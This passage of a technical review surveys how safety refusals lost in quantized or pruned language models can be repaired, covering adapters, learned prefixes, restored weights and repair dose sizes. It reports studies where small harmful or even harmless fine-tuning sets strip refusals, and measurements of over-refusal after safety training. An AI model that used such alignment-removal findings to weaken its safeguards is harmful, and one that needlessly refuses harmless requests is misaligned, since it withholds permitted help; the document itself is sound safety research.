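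The adapter needs little memory but slows the model noticeably. For Llama-2-7B, Arif and colleagues trained a rank-16 adapter with 40 million parameters, which take 80 MB at 16 bits, compared with about 3.4 GB for a 4-bit copy of the model. The adapter added 24% to the running time, and a rank-1 adapter with a sixteenth as many parameters still added 22.5%. Most of the delay therefore seems to come from the extra operations in every layer, and a lower rank barely reduces it. In *Scale-QLoRA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar slowdown in a single run on a 4-bit model, where a separate adapter added 5.6% to the time for processing the prompt and 24% to the time for generating the reply.

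### Merging into quantized weights

Merging the adapter into the weights removes this delay, but the quantized build can store weights only at its own levels. In the earlier 4-bit example, the levels were 0.016 apart and a weight of 0.045 became 0.040. If the adapter adds 0.003 to that stored weight, the sum is 0.043, which rounds back to 0.040. An update has to reach half a step, or 0.008, to change the weight, and then the weight moves by the full 0.016.

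Rounding the adapter by itself before adding it doesn't help if it uses the same step, because 0.003 then rounds to zero. For a weight *w* that already sits on a level and an update *d*, the two procedures give the same result as long as the sum stays within the range:

round(*w* + *d*) = *w* + round(*d*)

An adapter with its own, finer step keeps more detail. If its values run from −0.004 to 0.004, sixteen levels are about 0.0005 apart, and 0.003 becomes 0.0029. But adding that to the stored weight of 0.04 gives 0.0429, which is not one of the build's levels. The software must either store the two parts separately, which brings back the extra work, or round the sum and lose the update. Q-resafe, from Chen and colleagues, rounds the adapter before adding it, so if it uses the build's step, updates smaller than half a step are rounded to zero.

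Someone who has the uncompressed weights can get a better result by adding the adapter to them and quantizing again. Uncompressed weights lie between the quantization levels. If they are spread evenly, an update of 0.003 moves about 0.003 / 0.016 = 19% of them past a midpoint, and each of those rounds to the next level, 0.016 away. The result is noisy, but the average change is the intended 0.003. In a finished build, every weight starts exactly on a level, 0.008 from the nearest midpoint, so rounding would erase the same update.

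Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured the loss in a model with 120 billion weights. Their adapter improved coding, not safety. They merged it into a 16-bit release of Nemotron-3.5 and, for comparison, into a release that mixes 8-bit and 4-bit weights. The table gives the size of the change in the stored weights as a share of the size of the adapter's update:

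| Part of the model | 16-bit release | Mixed release |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 34% | 12% (8-bit) |
| Mamba layers, an alternative to attention | 32% | 8% (8-bit) |
| Shared experts, sub-networks that process every token | 37% | 0% (4-bit) |
| All adapted parts | 34% | 7% |

Even 16-bit weights can take only discrete values, so an update changes a stored weight only if it is at least roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight's value. Only 2.6% of the updates were that large, and no stored values changed in the 4-bit experts.

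The part of the update that survives also points in a different direction from the original update. The cosine similarity between them was 0.24 to 0.28 in the 16-bit release and 0.11 to 0.14 in the 8-bit parts of the mixed release. Whether a weight moves depends on the spacing of the levels around it, not on how much the weight matters for the task. When Sandha and colleagues trained an ordinary adapter on the same data and merged it, most of its gain on coding benchmarks disappeared.

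Smaller updates lose a larger share of their changes when merged into 16-bit weights. After five training steps, 7% of the update would have survived merging into the 16-bit release, compared with 34% after 100 steps. This is a problem for a short repair, which may change each weight only slightly. A higher learning rate would make the changes larger but could also disturb abilities that survived compression.

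In a 4-bit build of Llama-3.1-8B, Li, Wang and colleagues found that merging undid most of what an adapter had learned. The model's accuracy at sorting bank customers' questions into categories fell from 93.0% before merging to 55.6% after. In their tests, quantizers with lower rounding error tended to erase more of the adapter, though there were exceptions. Such a quantizer picks the stored weights closest to the sum of the old weights and the update, and when the update is small, those are usually the old weights.

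Neither study measured refusal. A refusal can depend on a small difference in probability between two opening tokens, so losing part of an update might undo the repair on many prompts or on hardly any. A developer who tests the build with its adapter attached but releases the merged version has not tested the model people will run.

### Making an update that survives

Sandha and colleagues solve the problem by rounding the sum of weights and adapter at every training step and computing the loss on the rounded weights. They pass the gradient through as if the rounding weren't there. Training can then adjust the part of the update that survives rounding, but no more of it survives than before. In the 16-bit release, about two-thirds still disappears. The merged 16-bit model scored 69.1 on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 60.7 for the original.

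Coarse formats need larger updates even with this method. In one run, Sandha and colleagues used the same learning rate for every format, and after 105 steps the 4-bit experts were still identical to the originals. A safety repair of a few dozen steps could likewise leave the model's behavior unchanged even though the adapter grew during training.

The software that merges the adapter must also use exactly the same rounding as training. Li, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points when the rounding rules matched, and by about one point when training and merging used different implementations of rounding to the nearest level.

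Their own method, Scale-QLoRA, avoids rounding the weights again. In NVFP4, a 4-bit format from the chipmaker Nvidia, each weight is a 4-bit code multiplied by a scale shared by a block of 16 neighbouring weights. Scale-QLoRA keeps the codes fixed and trains only the scales, which it rounds to their stored format during training. If training raises a block's scale from 0.010 to 0.011, weights with the codes 2, −3 and 0 change from 0.020, −0.030 and 0 to 0.022, −0.033 and 0. Putting the old scales back restores the old model exactly. Zeros also stay zero, which would suit a pruned and quantized model. The weights in a block can only grow or shrink together, but in these tests the method did about as well as training all the weights with rounding.

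*QA-LoRA* (2023) restricts the adapter to adding the same amount to every weight in a group, so that the group's offset can absorb the change. In the example, raising the minimum *m* by 0.003 moves the weight from 0.040 to 0.043 and raises the rest of its group by the same amount. This works if the format stores offsets precisely enough, but NVFP4 has no offset. In a pruned model, the change would also make zeroed weights nonzero. *LoTA-QAF* (2025) restricts the adapter to moving weights by whole quantization levels, so merging requires no rounding.

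### Merging into a pruned model

Magnitude pruning and Wanda leave zeros scattered through each weight matrix. An adapter's product *BA* rarely contains exact zeros, so merging it makes the pruned weights nonzero again. For example, adding the updates 0.003, 0.002, −0.001 and 0.004 to the weights 0.10, 0, −0.05 and 0 gives 0.103, 0.002, −0.051 and 0.004, and sparsity falls from 50% to 0%. The merged model needs as much storage as it did before pruning, and hardware no longer has zeros to skip.

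A mask *M*, with a 0 at every pruned position and a 1 everywhere else, prevents this:

merged weights = *W* + *M* ⊙ *BA*

where ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The four weights become 0.103, 0, −0.051 and 0. The mask has to cover the product, because masking the adapter's two thin matrices, as Q-resafe does, could not protect individual zeros.

Applying the pruning mask only after training discards part of what the adapter learned, much as rounding does. If half the matrix's weights are pruned and the update is spread evenly across the matrix, the mask removes half of the update's squared norm. Applying the mask during training avoids this problem because the training loss is then computed with the masked weights. A separate adapter needs no mask, but it adds computation to a model that was pruned to run faster.

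Removing whole layers leaves no scattered zeros, so an adapter for the remaining layers can be merged without a mask. If those layers are also quantized, rounding can still erase the update.

### Projecting an adapter towards safety

People who download a build often fine-tune it for their own task, which creates an adapter that may weaken refusal. *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026) proposes projecting quantized weights back into a safety-aligned subspace, but its initial experiments project only the adapter and leave the quantized weights fixed.

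The subspace comes from the difference between the uncompressed aligned model and its uncompressed base version, which shows the directions that safety training changed. Projection keeps the part of an update that lies along those directions and drops the rest. In two dimensions, with the first axis as the safe direction, the update (3, 4) would become (3, 0). SafeLoRA, one of the two methods that Le tested, selects which parts of the adapter to project by the cosine similarity between the update before and after projection, which is 0.6 in this example. The other method, SPLoRA, uses a different similarity measure and can also remove parts of the adapter.

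Le fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and a GPTQ build of it on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. These are the resulting ASRs:

| Model | Ordinary adapter | SafeLoRA | SPLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 89.42% | 0.19% | 0.38% |
| GPTQ | 83.65% | 0.19% | 0% |

Summary quality hardly changed. But the projection removed damage from harmful fine-tuning, not from quantization. Removing the adapter would leave the plain GPTQ build, so if rounding had already weakened that build's refusals, projecting the adapter probably wouldn't restore them. Le also suspects that a subspace from uncompressed models may fit a 4-bit build poorly, and suggests deriving one from the quantized weights next.

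In Le's experiment, the quantized model ended up slightly safer than the uncompressed one after the same fine-tuning. *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning*, an ICML 2026 paper, instead finds that quantized models lose their safety more easily in later fine-tuning. Le's experiment is a weak test of this, because 100 harmful examples broke both models so thoroughly that there was little room for a difference. If the ICML finding holds for repaired builds, later fine-tuning could quickly undo a repair, and whoever fine-tunes a repaired build should measure refusals again.

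The ICML paper's remedy, ExSQF, starts the adapter from the quantization error combined with a safety projection, then corrects it after training. For the weight in the example, the error is 0.045 − 0.040 = 0.005. An adapter that reproduced every such error would restore the uncompressed model, but a low-rank adapter can reproduce only a small part of them. If the errors in an *n* by *n* matrix behave like independent noise, each unit of rank can cancel at most about 4/*n* of their total squared size. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 16, that is 16 × 4 / 4,096, or 1.6%. The projection may help by concentrating this small capacity on the errors that affect safety. The paper reports that ExSQF recovers more safety than earlier methods, including one for full-precision models.

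### Learned prefixes

A learned prefix changes no weights, so it avoids rounding and masking. Each trained vector acts like one extra token. For Llama-2-7B, a prefix of 50 vectors contains 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers. Arif and colleagues call this kind of prefix a safety policy patch and compare it to a software update. Their patch file is 4.71 MB.

They tested it on 4-bit versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Compression had not caused the problem. The researchers had fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions, which made them over-compliant. Separately, they fine-tuned a safe teacher for each model on refusals. The prefix started as the vectors for a written instruction to refuse harmful requests, and training then adjusted it towards the teacher's answers. Llama Guard 3 judged the replies to 320 HarmBench requests:

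| Model | ASR, no patch | ASR, written instruction | ASR, learned prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.0% | 40.3% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% |

Training the vectors clearly achieved more than writing an instruction. The zeros call for some caution, though, because with 320 prompts the true rate could still be almost 1%, and Llama Guard 3 had also selected the training pairs. In a separate comparison of starting points, the same kind of prefix for Mistral-7B left an ASR of about 2%. The perplexity figures are also odd, because the patched model and its teacher have the same value to four decimal places for all three models. Identical replies would explain this, but the paper's examples differ by a few words.

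On toxicity, Arif and colleagues compared the prefix with adapters in an uncompressed Llama-2-7B:

| Patch | Trainable numbers | Reduction in toxicity | Added running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, rank 16 | 40 million | 73% | 24% |
| Adapter, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 69% | 22.5% |
| Prefix, 50 vectors | 0.2 million | 69% | 2.5% |

The prefix worked almost as well as the larger adapter with about 200 times fewer parameters. It was also faster, but in an uncompressed model that comparison is somewhat unfair to the adapter, because a developer could merge the adapter into the weights and remove most of the delay. In a quantized model, merging may erase the adapter's effect, so the speed comparison is more relevant.

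A prefix takes up more memory at run time than on disk because its vectors, like any other tokens, leave entries in the cache at every layer. In Llama-2-7B at 16 bits, each position takes about 0.5 MB, so a 50-vector prefix takes up 26 MB and 50 positions of the model's context. Longer prefixes worked better, with average maximum toxicity falling from about 0.28 with 10 vectors to 0.24 with 50 and 0.14 with 100.

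Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, favour prefixes more strongly. They worked with 4-bit versions of four models with 1 to 3 billion weights. Their teacher was the 4-bit model combined with a guard model, rather than the uncompressed model. The guard model checks each finished reply and replaces an unsafe one with a fixed refusal. The patch could therefore make a model safer than it was before compression, and the study doesn't show how much safety quantization had removed.

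The guard estimates the probability that a reply is safe. If the estimate is 0.1, training moves the patched model towards giving that reply a probability of 0.1 and the fixed refusal a probability of 0.9, and stops adjusting each probability once it reaches its target. Alfarra and colleagues used this loss to train prefixes of 100 vectors, and adapters with about as many parameters as the prefixes, at seven learning rates. In both models they compared, the prefix produced a higher share of safe replies on HarmBench than the adapter at every learning rate, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points.

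This seems to conflict with Arif and colleagues' results, where the adapter did as well or better. But Alfarra and colleagues' adapters were limited to rank 2 or 3 so that they would have as many trainable values as the prefixes. On a phone, the limits are memory and time, and the number of trainable values is a poor guide to how much of either a patch needs. Rank 16 ran almost as fast as rank 1 in Arif and colleagues' test, so a developer who accepts the delay of an adapter has little reason to keep its rank so low. Together, the results favour prefixes when speed matters most, but they don't show that a prefix beats an adapter of ordinary size.

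The measured safety gain also depends on the judge. Alfarra and colleagues trained with a small version of Llama Guard 3 and tested with a larger one. According to the larger version's labels, the prefix raised the share of safe replies by about 20 percentage points in two of the models. When Granite Guardian, which comes from a different family, judged the replies, the share rose from 92.25% to 98.25% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama and from 95.75% to 98.5% for the 3-billion-parameter one. Part of the larger gain may therefore reflect what Llama Guard specifically labels as unsafe.

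For the larger Llama, the prefix added 9% to the computation per token with a context of 512 tokens, while running the guard model added 39%. The prefix also lowered the model's scores on a phone, from 52.5% to 48.5% in school mathematics and from 68.9% to 65.4% in following instructions.

Prefixes do not combine easily. Arif and colleagues trained one against toxic text and another against gender bias, both for Llama-2-7B, then tried several ways of using them together. The toxic rate is the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic reply in 25 attempts:

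| Patch | Toxic rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Toxicity prefix alone | 43% |
| Average of the two prefixes | 100% |
| Second prefix trained after the first and placed beside it | 83% |
| One prefix trained on toxicity, then on bias | 58% |

Averaging two separately trained prefixes removed all of the benefit. Such prefixes can reach similar results through quite different vectors, so their average may not resemble either one. Concatenating them did little better, although the paper's conclusion recommends it. To repair both refusals and another fault, it is probably better to train one prefix for both from the start.

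Arif and colleagues also used attacks that keep changing the prompt to get a harmful answer. With the same number of attempts, the patched models resisted about as well as their safe teachers, while the unpatched models failed completely. The prefix protects a service whose operator controls it, but someone who runs the model on their own computer can delete it.

### Putting pruned weights back

A developer who has the uncompressed weights of a pruned model can restore some of them without any training. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for choosing which weights to restore, mainly for models that take images as well as text.

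The method first looks for attention heads that matter for safety. A head is one of several parallel units in a layer that combine information from different tokens. The method nearly switches off each head in turn by multiplying one of its matrices by a tiny number, then measures how much the model's internal response to harmful requests changes. It selects the few heads with the largest effect.

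Within those heads, the method uses Wanda, SparseGPT or SNIP to score each weight twice, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on answers to harmless ones. It restores a pruned weight that ranks high for safety and only narrowly missed the cut for usefulness. At 50% sparsity, pruning keeps the top 50% of weights by usefulness. If the method extends that limit to 70%, it restores a weight that is 58% of the way down the usefulness ranking and in the top 20% for safety. A weight 90% of the way down stays at zero, however important it is for safety.

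These are average ASRs on two sets of harmful requests with images, all at 50% sparsity:

| Model | Pruning method | Unpruned | Pruned | Restored | Lost safety recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | SNIP | 1.9% | 6.4% | 4.2% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Wanda | 1.9% | 14.5% | 11.0% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | SparseGPT | 1.9% | 3.1% | 2.7% | 34% |
| Qwen2-VL | Wanda | 6.8% | 22.2% | 16.8% | 35% |
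| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | Wanda | 14.7% | 17.6% | 14.6% | 104% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | Wanda | 15.3% | 18.1% | 17.1% | 37% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | Wanda | 12.9% | 17.7% | 17.0% | 15% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | Wanda | 2.7% | 9.0% | 7.9% | 17% |

Apart from one outlier, the method recovered between 15% and 49% of the lost safety. The outlier had lost only 2.9 points, so even a small recovery is a large percentage of the loss. It is also the best of four settings that Li, Yi and colleagues report on the same measure, and the worst of the four recovered 54%.

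In every case, the method restored fewer than 200 of every million pruned weights, so the patch is small and the model stays almost as sparse as before. However, some hardware runs faster when exactly two of every four weights are zero, and restoring a weight breaks that pattern in its group. With pruning to this pattern, the method recovered about 21% of the lost safety in both Qwen models.

The method assumes that a few components matter much more for refusal than the rest. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, tested a similar assumption by doing the reverse. They ran LLaVA-v1.6-13B on pairs of harmful and harmless inputs, swapped activations between the two runs, and ranked 81 components by how much this changed the balance between refusing and complying. Then they pruned selected components to 50% sparsity and counted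 coherent refusals:

| Pruned components | Coherent refusals | Incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 0% |
| The 30 most "safety-critical" | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| 30 at random, average of ten trials | 32.6% | 2.2% |
| The other 51 | 27.7% | 12.6% |

Pruning the supposedly critical components did no more harm to refusal than pruning random ones. The projector, which passes image information to the language model, had the highest score, but pruning it alone still left 35.8% coherent refusals. Elluru and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on a pathway spread across the middle layers. Their control is imperfect because a random choice of 30 out of 81 components includes about 11 of the critical ones on average. The last group is also larger, which may explain some of its greater damage.

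This makes a random control important, but it doesn't prove that restoring selected weights is useless. Restoring a component can help even if others can replace it when it is missing. Li, Yi and colleagues also choose individual weights inside single heads, while Elluru and colleagues pruned much larger components. To show that the safety scores matter, Li, Yi and colleagues would need to compare their method with restoring the same number of similarly useful weights from random heads. Their closest comparison restores whole heads, which left Qwen2.5-VL with a SafeBench ASR of 9.4%, against 9.0% for selected weights, a difference of two answers on 500 prompts.

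One result suggests that much of the benefit of restoring weights may be general rather than specific to safety. At 60% sparsity, restoring weights raised Qwen2-VL's average score on two tests of ordinary ability from 48.2% to 63.4%, but lowered its ASR only from 27.1% to 25.6%.

The evidence for text-only models is very limited. Li, Yi and colleagues pruned two of them with Wanda at 50% sparsity and gave each 100 harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave no harmful answers before pruning, six after pruning and four after restoration. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the counts were 4, 23 and 19. Restoration therefore prevented a net two harmful answers in Qwen and four in Llama, fewer than the six needed for significance in a paired test with 100 prompts.

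## How many examples and training steps a repair needs

Fine-tuned models at full precision have regained their refusals after training on between one and about a thousand examples, in as few as ten updates. How much training a compressed model needs is largely unknown. No published study seems to plot refusal against the number of repair examples for a compressed model, and the closest studies report how much training they used in units that are hard to compare.

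### Converting between units

Researchers may give the size of a repair in distinct harmful prompts, preference pairs, tokens, optimizer updates or GPU hours. An update is one change to the weights, which the software makes after each batch of examples:

updates = epochs × (examples / batch size, rounded up)

Training on 300 examples for three epochs with a batch size of 16 takes 57 updates, or 19 per epoch (300 / 16 = 18.75, rounded up). Training once on 912 different examples, or 57 times on a single batch of 16, would also take 57 updates, but the three runs would probably have different effects on the model.

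If half of the 300 prompts are harmless, the repair set contains only 150 distinct harmful prompts. If refusals average 60 tokens and ordinary answers average 240, one epoch trains on 9,000 tokens of refusals and 36,000 tokens of ordinary answers, so refusals make up only a fifth of the tokens. Preference training needs two answers per prompt, which roughly doubles the work. GPU hours are a poor guide to the amount of data because they also depend on the hardware and the length of the answers.

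None of these units measure how many prompts the compressed model gets wrong. If compression made the model stop refusing 5% of harmful prompts, its responses to only seven or eight of the 150 would need repair.

### Small doses on uncompressed models

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, taught refusal to models that had never had safety training. They trained adapters for LLaMA-7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Training ran for four epochs at a batch size of 128, which is 600 to 700 updates. In the runs with only 100 of them, the average batch contained less than one safety example.

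Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe responses to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions in one test set. A second model scored the harmfulness of responses to several sets of harmful and controversial prompts. The scores began to fall at 100 safety examples and were much lower at 500 to 1,000. At 2,000, the first model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as one asking where to shoot a photo. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also reports that too many safety examples during fine-tuning can make a model reject harmless queries.

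Models trained on harmful requests phrased as questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on requests phrased as instructions, so a repair set should probably include both. Bianchi and colleagues generated the test responses with 8-bit versions of their models, so the new refusals at least survived mild rounding.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, used 1,000 examples to make five reasoning models safer. These models write out their reasoning before they answer. They were versions of Qwen and Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, and were much less safe than the ordinary chat versions. Training ran for five epochs at a batch size of 128, or 40 updates. For the model with 8 billion weights, this took 45 minutes on eight GPUs, or six GPU hours.

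The tests used 1,033 prompts from four sets, including jailbreaks. For two of the models, the researchers also compared their examples with SafeChain, an existing set of 40,000. These are the average shares of safe responses:

| Training data | Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | Qwen, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 at random | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3% | 70.6% |
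| STAR-1, 1,000 with medium quality scores | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 with top quality scores | 90.3% | 93.3% |

Using forty times as many SafeChain examples added only 3.5 to 5.2 points, while replacing 1,000 SafeChain examples with the 1,000 best STAR-1 examples added about 25. Producing those STAR-1 examples took much more work than their number suggests. DeepSeek-R1 answered nearly 41,000 harmful prompts, GPT-4o gave full marks to 2,368 of the answers, and the researchers kept 1,000 of those for variety.

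Each example also included a long chain of reasoning, which an ordinary chat model doesn't need. Three chat models gained 14.3 points on average from the answers alone and 10.7 from the answers with reasoning. A repair for a compressed chat model can probably use short refusals, which would save most of the tokens.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, reduced the dose to one example. They first fine-tuned chat models on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. They then trained each model for ten epochs on a single exchange, in which a user asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant declines. With one example, an epoch is one update, so the repair took ten updates. On Llama-2-7B-Chat it took a minute or two. These are the ASRs on the 330 prompts of HEx-PHI:

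| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair worked almost as well after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples. It even worked when the harmful data included the same question about security checks with a harmful answer. Adding more safety examples barely lowered the attack success rate further and noticeably reduced the models' accuracy at writing database queries.

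All three models ended up with a lower ASR than they had originally. This may be because they became more likely to refuse requests in general, which the usefulness tests were not designed to detect. Those tests covered database queries, mathematics, summaries and general knowledge.

A search picked the single example from 256 candidates by estimating how closely a model trained on it would match the original model on harmful prompts and the fine-tuned model on its task. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, where harmful fine-tuning had raised the ASR to 95.2%, three general refusals each lowered it to between 0% and 0.3%. Refusals about specific subjects left it between 0.6% and 16.4%, with malware the worst. A random example would probably still help a great deal, but less reliably.

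Fu and colleagues provide a comparison between a small and a large dose with on-policy distillation, again at full precision. The small runs used 96 harmful prompts and between 96 and 960 harmless ones, which comes to between 9 and about 50 updates over three epochs. The main run used 40,000 prompts and up to 1,875 updates. Each cell gives the rate before training, after the small dose and after the large one:

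| Model | Harmful answers on HarmBench (%) | Harmless prompts refused on WildBenign (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2 / 5.1 / 4.4 | 0.2 / 23.5 / 7.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.0 / 9.3 / 0.3 | 0.0 / 19.0 / 20.8 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 88.2 / 34.7 / 25.0 | 0.5 / 16.5 / 8.7 |

The small dose achieved at least 84% of the large dose's reduction in harmful answers. In two of the three models, the large dose led to far fewer needless refusals. However, the small-dose figures are averages over runs with different numbers of harmless prompts, and the rate of needless refusals varied widely between those runs. Fu and colleagues also chose each run's best epoch by its score on the test sets, which inflates the results for both doses.

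The training method matters even with few examples. Fu and colleagues trained two models on 8 to 128 harmful prompts with various numbers of harmless ones. On-policy distillation scored better than supervised training on a combined measure of harmful answers and needless refusals in 46 of the 48 combinations.

### Why a few examples might be enough

A weakened model may still be able to recognize and refuse a harmful request, but no longer do so by default. Training then has to restore an existing response, which should take far less data than teaching a new one. Bianchi and colleagues found a hint of this retained ability in their model trained without safety examples. It responded safely when asked for its opinion of a hateful claim, but it would still write an argument for the claim when told to.

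*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for dormant refusal in full-precision models. Fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples raised the ASR of some aligned models from near zero to as much as 85.7%. The researchers used the activations after each layer to score possible opening tokens, then compared the strongest refusal token with the strongest compliant one. In the weakened model, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. Starting the reply with a fixed refusal phrase lowered the ASR by 50% without training.

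*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that a reasoning model became safer again after researchers pruned neurons related to reasoning. Removing neurons does not add knowledge of what to refuse, so the model must already have had that knowledge. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a repair that needs no training steps. It copies the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model's weights.

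Zhang and colleagues attribute their one-example result to the structure of the gradient, which describes how training on an example would change the weights. In four models, 20 directions accounted for 86% to 95% of the gradient's squared size in a weight matrix. The gradient from one general refusal also overlapped strongly with the average gradient from the whole candidate set. If most refusals push the weights in nearly the same direction, training on one can have much the same effect as training on many.

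The gradient's concentration in a few directions is weaker evidence than it looks. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum with one term per token, and each term adds at most one direction. A 30-token exchange therefore can't produce more than 30 directions, whatever its content. The overlap between different refusals is better evidence for the explanation.

They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of updates grows with the number of important directions, not with the size of the model. In their experiments, Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights all converged within ten epochs. But the proof covers only the loss on the training example, so it doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse other requests.

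How far the weights move may matter more than the number of examples. In another experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zhang and colleagues added the main directions of the safety gradient straight to the weights, scaled by a strength setting. The attack success rate stayed relatively high at low settings and dropped sharply above 0.8. Above 1.2, the model began refusing harmless requests.

This could make the one-example recipe too weak for some quantized models. Its learning rate was 0.00002. Adam, a common optimizer, typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate per update, so ten updates would move it by at most about 0.0002. In the earlier 4-bit example, a weight had to move 40 times as far, by 0.008, to reach the next level. Merging such a repair into the build would change nothing without more updates or a higher learning rate.

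### When refusal is damaged

If compression has damaged a model's understanding of requests, a few examples should not be enough to repair it. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, measured how such damage grows in three chat models as precision falls. Perplexity changed by less than 0.2% at 8 bits, but rose by 2.8% to 10.5% at 4 bits and by 10.2% to 83.3% at 3 bits.

They tested social bias, not refusal, but the task also required the models to hold back. Each question asked about people from different groups without giving enough information to answer, so the correct choice was always "unknown". The researchers took the questions on which the uncompressed model had never chosen the stereotype and counted how many drew at least one stereotyped answer at 3 bits:

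| Model | Rise in perplexity at 3 bits | Questions with new stereotyped answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.5% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.2% | 17.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 83.3% | 21.1% |

Mistral had the smallest rise in perplexity but almost three times as many new stereotyped answers as Qwen. Perplexity is therefore a poor way to tell whether a lost refusal is dormant or damaged.

Chen and colleagues' repair worked much less well at 2 bits than at 4, which fits the idea that severe rounding does damage a repair can't easily undo. More examples might have closed that gap, but Chen and colleagues didn't vary the number.

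A tester can check whether the build still responds differently to harmful and harmless requests by using pairs of prompts with similar wording. For each prompt, the tester subtracts the compliance score from the refusal score at the first token of the reply. The model tends to refuse when this margin is positive. This is a better test than forcing the model to begin with a refusal, which is insufficient because even a base model will usually continue one.

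Suppose the average margin is −1 for harmful prompts and −5 for harmless ones. The build complies with both, but raising every margin by 3 changes the averages to 2 and −2, which restores the refusals without adding needless ones. A few examples might be enough for such a shift. If the averages are instead −3 and −3.5, any shift large enough to make the build refuse the harmful prompts will also make it refuse most of the harmless ones. The build then has to relearn the difference between them, which probably takes many varied examples or a round of healing first.

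Prosvirnin and colleagues' similar measure fell only slightly in a 4-bit build, but that build had not become less safe, so we can infer little from this result about builds that have lost many refusals.

### Budgets used on compressed models

| Study | Compressed model | Reported dose | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, 4-bit | 1 epoch, 1.2 GPU hours, number of examples unclear | ASR |
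| Dhoka and colleagues | Small models with layers removed | 1 million or 4.48 million tokens | Refusal of unsafe and benign prompts |
| Li, Yi and colleagues | Vision-language models, 50% sparsity | Fewer than 200 of every million pruned weights restored, no training | ASR |
| Lee and colleagues | Mi:dm-7B, 4-bit | 50,000 prompts | Harmlessness score |
| Nema and colleagues | Four pruned and quantized models | 256 texts, 200 updates | None |

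Only Dhoka and colleagues come close to comparing two amounts of repair data. Their pruned Qwen model, healed on a mixture that included safety examples, reproduced the unpruned model's refusal behaviour at both 1 million and 4.48 million tokens. Without safety examples in the mixture, the healed model refused only 50% of unsafe prompts, compared with 97% before pruning. At 200 tokens per answer, even 1 million tokens amounts to 5,000 answers, so the result doesn't show whether 100 would be enough.

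### An experiment to measure the dose

A direct test would compare a mildly and a severely compressed build of the same model, such as a 4-bit GPTQ build and a 2-bit build. Both would need to have lost refusals but still write coherent text. Copies of each build would be trained on 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful prompts paired with the original model's refusals, and one copy would be left untrained. Each of these training runs would also include the same set of harmless prompts with the original model's answers, in separate batches. A further run on the harmless prompts alone would show how much they contribute to the repair.

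The number of updates should stay the same however many examples are used. With 16 examples per batch, 63 updates on harmful prompts cover a set of 1,000 examples once, while smaller sets repeat to fill the batches. Saving the model after 5, 10, 20 and 63 of these updates would separate the effect of more examples from that of more training.

Five random seeds, each drawing different examples, would show how much the results depend on the choice of examples. Four non-zero doses, five seeds and two builds make 40 short training runs. Each repaired build should then be tested, in the form people will run, on at least 300 new harmful prompts and a similar number of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

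If refusal is dormant, the refusal rate on harmful prompts should return to the original model's level within the first ten or so examples, while the rate on harmless prompts barely changes. If the compressed model can no longer distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, both rates should rise together after a few examples. They might separate at 1,000 examples, which would mean the model can relearn the difference, but not from a brief repair.

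## What a repair does to harmless requests

Training a model to refuse harmful requests often makes it refuse harmless ones too, so a repair can lower ASR partly by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. Dhoka and colleagues provide the best evidence on compressed models. They measured refusals of both harmful and harmless requests before pruning, after pruning and after healing.

### Tests for over-refusal

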